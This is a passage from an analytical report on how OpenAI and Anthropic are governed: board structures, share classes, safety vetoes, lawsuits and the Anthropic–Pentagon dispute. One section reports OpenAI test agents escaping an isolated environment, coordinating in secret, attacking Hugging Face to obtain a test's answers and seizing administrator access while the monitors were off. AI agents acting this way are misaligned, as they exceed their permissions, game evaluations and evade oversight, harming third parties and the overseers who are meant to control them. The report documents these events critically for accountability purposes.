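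Class N control can also be used to block a takeover. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a bid from Elon Musk. If the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their exclusive right to appoint the company's board protects them and its managers from shareholders but does little for the public.

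### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

On most matters the company's directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests, as the directors of any PBC do, but on safety and security issues they may consider only the mission. If delaying a model by a month would cost $1 billion in sales but lower the risk of a serious accident, the directors could not count the lost sales as a reason to go ahead. They might still argue that the lost revenue would harm the mission, since OpenAI pays for its safety research out of what it earns and raises. The rule therefore relies on directors not using the mission as a pretext for protecting shareholders' interests.

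The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, has the most direct power over these decisions. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the company and the Foundation gives the committee what the memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get.

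The scope of this veto is unclear. OpenAI has not released the September 2024 board document that fully describes the committee's authority, and it has not said what it counts as a safety and security issue. Nothing explicitly extends the mission-only rule to lobbying, for example, where commercial interests and the mission could easily conflict. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a follow-up on OpenAI's compliance, also asks whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

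### What the attorneys general can still do

Once the attorneys general agreed not to object, they could no longer delay a deal that OpenAI badly wanted. The agreements give them regular information instead. Under the California agreement, senior company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

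The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. A notice that omits material facts doesn't count as filed, which discourages OpenAI from using a vague one to start the 21 days. The attorney general can't forbid the change himself and would have to persuade a court to stop it, but the 21 days give him time to prepare.

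The attorney general could argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission. The Not For Private Gain statement explains that this matters because only shareholders can sue an ordinary PBC for neglecting its public purpose, and they may have profited from the neglect. At OpenAI, an attorney general can act against the nonprofit's directors for appointing the wrong people to the company's board, failing to remove them, or allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorney general can also enforce the memorandum in San Francisco's Superior Court, and neither side can end it alone.

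### The Microsoft clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to exclude AGI. From 2019, OpenAI licensed Microsoft only its "pre-AGI" technology, and Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The nonprofit could therefore keep AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity. The terms also gave OpenAI leverage over its largest investor because, as Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI early.

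A contract needs a more exact test than the one in OpenAI's charter. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) cites a press report that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is an odd definition, because a good enough advertising business might meet it while an AI system that could design weapons better than any human might not. But it makes sense as protection for Microsoft, since OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off before it had the means to pay Microsoft in full.

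The restructuring needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft used this leverage to negotiate better terms. Under the terms announced in October (Microsoft, 2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A declaration would also matter much less, because Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its rights to confidential research. The research rights covered models that OpenAI built only for internal use and would expire in 2030 at the latest. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with partners other than OpenAI.

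In February 2026 the two companies said that these terms still stood, but they replaced them in April. According to Microsoft (2026), its license to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and the news site The Decoder also reports that it is gone. Under the published terms, a declaration of AGI would no longer affect the arrangement between the two companies.

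The attorneys general's right to notice does not clearly cover changes to a commercial contract like this one. So OpenAI and Microsoft could agree to remove a provision that was once one of the nonprofit's main ways to withhold AGI from commercial use. The nonprofit now has to rely on its safety veto and its power to choose directors.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the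 same day.

The judge dismissed the claims as untimely and, according to Fortune (2026), said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. The jury decided only whether the claims met the filing deadline, so OpenAI won the case without any court deciding whether its leaders betrayed the charity's purpose. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, The Decoder (2026) reports. His appeal may be difficult because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

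Kolter testified at the trial that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the veto works. But the testimony doesn't show which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever required a significant sacrifice from OpenAI.

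### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models caused serious harm without being released. The company was testing the hacking abilities of experimental AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Around 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems.

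OpenAI had warnings. Not For Private Gain put together a timeline from the company's own disclosures and press reports:

- Agents were using an improvised message board from May 12, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this communication that month without understanding what it meant.
- On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
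- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- The monitors that read the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI had described as important, were not running on these evaluations.

OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the attack.

These were all safety and security decisions, so the directors should have considered only the mission, and the committee had the authority to step in. Its remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them. But the committee can only act on what it knows, and it isn't public whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes. A release has a date and a final review, which give the committee an obvious chance to block it, but staff don't need the committee's approval to restart a test.

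OpenAI afterwards published a technical report and said the committee would oversee its investigation. It promised better isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control.

### Who sits on the boards

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. A director who has approved an ambitious launch schedule for the company must then judge for the Foundation whether it is safe. The agreements require yearly training on how to keep the two sets of duties separate. This might help an honest director who is confused about them, but it doesn't provide an independent judgment from someone who had no part in the original decision.

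Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board until September 9, 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano helped develop one of the main methods of training language models while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021 to found a research center on AI alignment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

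His appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics a year after the deal, calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after Hugging Face. The timing does look convenient, but a company that wanted a quiet committee would be unlikely to have chosen someone who says such things in public. Two directors can't outvote nine, but on the committee they can ask for information and make it harder for the others to say that nobody warned them.

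The critics also object to the directors' business interests. OpenAI agreed that a majority of the company's directors would be independent, but the board decides which directors count as independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company. According to the *Report Card*, he holds more than $2 billion in stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI. The two directors who joined in July 2026 also lead firms that are significant OpenAI customers. Several people responsible for slowing OpenAI down when necessary would therefore lose money if it slowed down, though this doesn't prove that anyone made a bad decision about safety.

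Part-time directors need staff to follow what thousands of employees are doing. The company must give the Foundation the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. These terms are generous on paper, but as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his testimony may be less damning than it sounds, but it fits badly with a structure that gives the nonprofit final authority over safety.

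Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the agreements' main terms. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the mission-only rule, the support owed to the Foundation and the independence of directors. It rated many of the others "presumed compliant", which often means that outsiders cannot check. For example, the meetings with the attorneys general and the contract behind the committee's veto are confidential.

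The two groups disagree about whether OpenAI has changed its mission. The *Report Card* says that the company quietly dropped the word "safety" during the restructuring, while Not For Private Gain reports no public change to the mission since then. They may be looking at different texts. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI can reword its other descriptions of the mission without amending that document.

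### Astra and its successor

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its own policy for deciding when a model is safe to develop further or release. The framework left the safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, the highest level, to a later update, which OpenAI was to write before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when it had not yet written the update, the company judged that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level in hacking. OpenAI paused some training and testing, announced new safeguards and said it would revise the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

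*Not For Private Gain* credits OpenAI with noticing the gap but objects that OpenAI was improvising protections when it needed them. The framework also predated the restructuring, so it did not cover the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow.

On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had called off the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It isn't clear whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the decision, advised it or heard about it afterwards.

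What the episode shows depends on who decided to shelve the model. If managers did so on their own, OpenAI's internal standards held on that occasion, but managers who set a standard can also relax it when a competitor pulls ahead. If the committee insisted against their wishes, the nonprofit's veto worked even with real money at stake. Managers may also have acted because they expected the committee to refuse. Vetoes often work this way, and outsiders can find almost no evidence when they do.

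### California sues

Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16, he sued the company and the Foundation in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous, but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

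The complaint also shows how little the state had been able to learn. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says that the company refused to give details of the rest and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A year earlier, it had promised his office "timely information about its operations" in their regular meetings, but Bonta evidently found what it said there insufficient.

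Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans deceptive business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. Either could be used against a developer with no nonprofit. He may have chosen them for tactical reasons. To show that directors breached their duty to the mission, the state would have to prove what they knew and why they acted, whereas the public can compare OpenAI's promises about monitoring with what happened in July. But Bonta also named the Foundation as a defendant, treating it as sharing responsibility with the company it was meant to oversee.

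The law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and for court orders to stop the practices. An order would probably constrain OpenAI more than the penalties, because a judge could punish the company for disobeying it, and neither the Foundation nor OpenAI's managers could lift it.

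OpenAI responds that California has singled it out. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems during 2026. But Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, and OpenAI is the only one of the three that promised two states it would put safety ahead of its shareholders' financial interests.

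## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its classes of shares

Anthropic's leaders wrote most of the limits on their own power. The company was never a charity, so it did not have to negotiate with attorneys general. The best-known limit is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who choose a majority of the company's directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it created a special share that gives its seven co-founders just over half the votes on most other matters.

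### How the trust works

The trust has seats for five trustees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes them as "financially disinterested" and as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price should find it easier to accept lower revenue for the sake of safety.

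The trust's power comes from the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove the "Class T directors". These directors make up a majority of the board. The share pays the trust nothing and gives it no say in ordinary shareholder votes.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. A trustee therefore needs the approval of the other trustees to stay on, but not that of managers or investors. The other trustees could drop a troublesome colleague within a year. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October 2026, when the fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist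 Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

### The board before the listing

A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out from the company's certificate of incorporation and its announcements who held the seven seats on the board in early October:

- Holders of common shares elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president.
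- Investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The vacancy mattered because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Four trust appointees could outvote the other three directors, but with only three appointees, a vote split along those lines would end 3–3 and Amodei would decide it. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but had not done so about five months after the resignation.

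### What outsiders could not see

Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation was public, but the trust agreement was not, nor was a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed. As loops points out, the voting agreement might have required the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, the trust's control of the board could have been much weaker than it looked.

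It was also unclear whether the trust could veto anything directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an opaque trust that can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The certificate suggests a weaker power, in which Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could presumably then ask its directors to stop them. A direct veto would have to be in one of the unpublished agreements.

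This secrecy made the trust a less credible commitment. The trust was supposed to reassure customers, legislators and the public by limiting Anthropic's leaders, but outsiders couldn't check who could remove that limit.

### The five classes of shares

Anthropic described its new structure in the S-1 on October 26. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported the same basic division when trading began on November 19, with 50.1% of general votes for the founders and four of the seven directors for the trust.

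| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, along with founders and other investors | One per share, but 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes, including on the other directors | No |
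| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Only Class A shares are on sale to the public. Anthropic warns buyers in the filing that they generally can't affect a shareholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote".

Class N shares have the same financial value as Class A shares but generally carry no votes. They are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N shares. Amazon and Google therefore can't vote on how Anthropic runs its business, though they have other leverage because they supply it with computing power. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares.

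Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic set aside roughly 5% of its stock, 846.8 million Class N shares, for a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, but it may not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Because Anthropic owns the fund outright, the fund does not act as a check on the company.

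OpenAI's Foundation has both a large financial stake and the power to choose directors. Anthropic divides these between a trust, which has power over the board but no financial stake, and a fund, which has a non-voting stake.

The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists the LLC's members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

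If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders support it by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also split 60–40 and the proposal passes. Public shareholders could decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked like this, which can't happen on a yes-or-no question if all seven founders take a side.

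Before the listing, the founders had no extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* first reported the plan to give them supervoting power in August 2026. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company at the time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Without special shares, the founders would have had little voting power once the public could buy stock.

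### Why new Class A shares do not dilute the founders' majority

In many companies with two classes of shares, each founder's share carries a fixed number of votes, perhaps ten. The founders' majority then shrinks whenever the company issues ordinary shares to other people. Anthropic's Class F share instead carries however many votes it takes to make up 50.1% of the total. If there are *A* Class A votes and *F* Class F votes, then

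*F* / (*A* + *F*) = 0.501, so *F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *A*, or about 1.004 × *A*.

If there were 10 billion Class A shares before the listing, the Class F share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956,351,354 new Class A shares at $83 each, while existing shareholders sold another 23.6 million. The existing shareholders' sales only change who owns the shares, but the new shares would raise the Class A total to about 10.96 billion. The Class F share's votes would automatically rise to about 11 billion, still 50.1% of the total.

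If the founders had held a fixed 10.04 billion votes, their share would have fallen to 47.8%. Anthropic's formula dilutes only the Class A holders, because the same 49.9% of the vote is divided among more shares. The founders also own Class A shares, so their total share of the vote is somewhat larger than 50.1%.

The founders can also keep control while giving away most of their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, there are roughly 17 billion shares, and the founders together own about 10%. After the gifts they would own about 2% but still direct 50.1% of general votes.

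### Who could delay a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that it expects to bring in $3 billion over the next three months, and some of its safety researchers want to spend those months testing it further.

Managers would make the first decision. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that executives and staff decide how to build, train, release and price Claude. Dario Amodei could probably order a delay himself, but releasing the model would be harder.

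The directors could then overrule him, because the board supervises management. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so they could lawfully give up the $3 billion to serve its purpose of developing AI responsibly or to benefit the people the company affects. They could also decide that the money was worth the risk. On safety questions, by contrast, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission.

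The board can act only if it hears about the dispute in time. In October, the members of its safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust. But Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that the filing does show who can pause a release, and that investors should ask whether this authority would survive a missed revenue target. Even a clear rule might not, since managers can make a model's risk look small when they describe it to the board.

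The trustees couldn't order the delay. According to Popular AI, Anthropic says in its S-1 that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They could advise the company and change the board. For example, if one of the four directors chosen by the trust had joined the three other directors to approve the release 4–3, the trustees could replace that director with someone who favored more testing. The new board might then vote 4–3 for the delay. But the trustees would have to learn about the dispute, agree on what to do and find a new director before the release date. With one trustee seat empty, they could also split 2–2.

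If all four of the trust's directors insisted on a delay, the founders couldn't use their Class F share to remove them, because it elects only the other three directors. The founders would have to persuade the directors or the trustees, or get employees to help them overrule the trust.

Employees could raise the alarm, refuse to work on the release or threaten to leave. Their Class E shares probably wouldn't help, because they carry votes only on limited matters. If most employees thought the board was being too cautious, they could also threaten to leave to make it back down, as OpenAI's employees did to their board in 2023.

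Public shareholders could put forward a resolution, but the founders could defeat it. Shareholders could also sue, though it would be hard to show that directors had failed to balance the several interests they must consider. Their most effective response would probably be to sell their shares. A falling share price would cost founders and employees money and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise capital.

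### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

Before the listing, the certificate of incorporation allowed the trust's special shares to be abolished only by converting them into ordinary shares, which required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. From this, loops inferred that any way of removing the trust against its will had to be in the unpublished trust agreement, which presumably let a large majority of shareholders do it.

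Employees now have a say in overruling the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. This is probably the main purpose of the Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as carrying votes on specified protections. Neither the founders nor public shareholders can remove the trust on their own.

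The cover page of the S-1 doesn't state how large a majority of employees would be needed, and the strength of the trust depends heavily on that threshold. Suppose there were 6,000 employees with one vote each. If a simple majority were enough, the founders would need 3,001 of them. If the rule required 85%, they would need 5,100, and 901 employees could protect the trust by refusing.

Even a high threshold may give little protection in a crisis. If the trust's directors threatened the value of employees' shares, Anthropic's employees might side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff did with Sam Altman. They might also side with the trust, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI. But the founders have some influence over who gets to vote, because they run the company that hires, promotes and pays employees.

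### What happens as founders leave

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% until fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. The remaining founders decide by majority, so control would become more concentrated as founders leave. Four people must agree when there are seven members, and three when there are five. With three members, two could outvote all the public shareholders combined.

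Once the Class F share is gone, only Class A holders will have general votes. They won't control the board, because the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees, who choose their own successors, would choose most of the directors, and no founders would hold a majority of the other votes.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes a further protection for that period. The board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so only about a third of the directors will face election in any year. If each group contained one of the three seats that shareholders elect, a hostile investor would need three annual elections to win them all, and the trust would still have its majority. Companies once widely used staggered terms to prevent takeovers, but most large US companies now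 elect every director each year.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If someone who doesn't support the company's mission gained control of the share, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a weak safeguard by itself, because the new holder could elect directors who interpreted "responsible development" very loosely, and only shareholders could sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

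### The argument over founder control

Anthropic's main argument for the structure is that investors can't force it to put profit before safety. An investment fund that bought every Class A share on the market couldn't elect a director against the founders' wishes. A government that took a stake couldn't either, although it could still regulate Anthropic or compel it to sell.

Investors accepted these terms because they wanted the shares. The offering was worth about $81 billion, and Anthropic could do without buyers who disliked its structure because it already had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account. But it had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power and will need more money. If Anthropic later has to sell shares to pay for this, investors can make demands before they buy, regardless of how much voting power the shares carry. The commitments also give Anthropic a reason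 to release profitable models on time.

Founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have lagged by 2.4 points. Founder control may not explain the difference, because founders of promising companies are in a better position to demand it. The comparison also covers only returns to shareholders, while the main question about Anthropic is how its leaders treat people who aren't shareholders.

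Anthropic's founders can't choose the whole board, as most founders with this kind of control can. The trust can appoint a board majority that disagrees with the founders. None of the four trustees is a director, so unlike most directors of OpenAI's Foundation, they can judge a decision they had no part in.

Critics reply that seven insiders have too much power over a technology that affects everyone. Anthropic justifies this in the filing by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise objects that public shareholders have to trust this claim, since they can't change the arrangement. The founders' pledge to give away most of their equity helps a little because they will gain less from a risky release, but they will also lose less from bad decisions. At the offering price, the 20% that each founder keeps would be worth about $4 billion, so they would still have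 a large financial interest in the company.

The trust's independence is also open to doubt, since the founders helped choose the first trustees and the trustees choose their own successors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission but also raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Most alternatives would give somebody else control of the trust. Investors would probably appoint people who favored profit, and a government could appoint its allies. It might be better to let several outside bodies each nominate a trustee, though someone would have to choose those bodies.

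Trustees also need to understand what they are overseeing. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports his view. Bernanke can recognize a badly run institution, and Stubbs advises the government on national security as a member of the scientific group JASON, but neither background would necessarily help them tell whether a model had hidden a dangerous ability during testing. The Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic's "mission needs machinery". For the trust, this could mean having its own technical staff and a right to see safety results before a model is released.

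The trust can add to the founders' influence through Anthropic's status under stock exchange rules. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some requirements, including having an independent committee for nominations and governance. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust still makes the final choice of its own directors, but a founder now helps oversee the board's governance.

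The trust also cannot remove the competition that Anthropic faces. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argues in the S-1 that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research. He adds that the company will host outside evaluators unilaterally, but will adopt the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" plan only if the whole industry does. A director whom the trust appointed might well agree with Anthropic. The board could delay a model for three months, but if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime, Anthropic would lose the revenue and the public might be no safer.

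The trust has never faced a public confrontation like the one at OpenAI in 2023, so there is little evidence of how its members would use their powers against the founders. In early 2026 the founders kept Anthropic's usage restrictions despite threats from the Pentagon, which suggests they will accept losses for some principles. But Anthropic had no public shareholders then, and the founders were defending their own decision rather than accepting someone else's.

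## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove two usage restrictions from its contracts with the US military. The restrictions barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted the contracts to allow "any lawful use." It responded to the refusal by trying to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and military contractors.

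### How Anthropic became a military supplier

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to adapt AI for use across the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI won awards of the same size that summer.

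Anthropic had already relaxed its usual terms for the military. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon users allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The two disputed restrictions had always been part of that policy, but the Pentagon still gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its written restrictions and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor.

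### The demand for "any lawful use"

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email.

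On January 9 Hegseth made the demand a general policy. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) gave officials 180 days, until about July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Defense One (2026), AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz calls the wording highly unusual. The order covered every supplier, including Google and xAI, so Anthropic couldn't expect to keep its terms by waiting for a different contract.

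Relations got worse after the US raid in early January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Michael's account in Fortune (2026), Anthropic asked the defense contractor Palantir about the use of its AI in the raid, and the Pentagon was shocked to realize how much it relied on Anthropic. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The record doesn't show what the executive's concern was, or that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

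### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", and made two threats:

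- The Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency.
- Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei (2026) publicly refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats Claude as essential to it. Those descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the threats are compatible as bargaining tactics, since the first would take away Anthropic's customers if it refused and the second would force it to comply.

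The Pentagon had sent new contract language the night before. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the new language had made "virtually no progress" and would let the military disregard the safeguards at will.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He added a third threat, of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

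The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded the company from supplying products or services for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about their latest draft: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

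The government carried out the first threat but not the second. Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, which later disagreed about whether the exclusion was legal.

### The Pentagon's case

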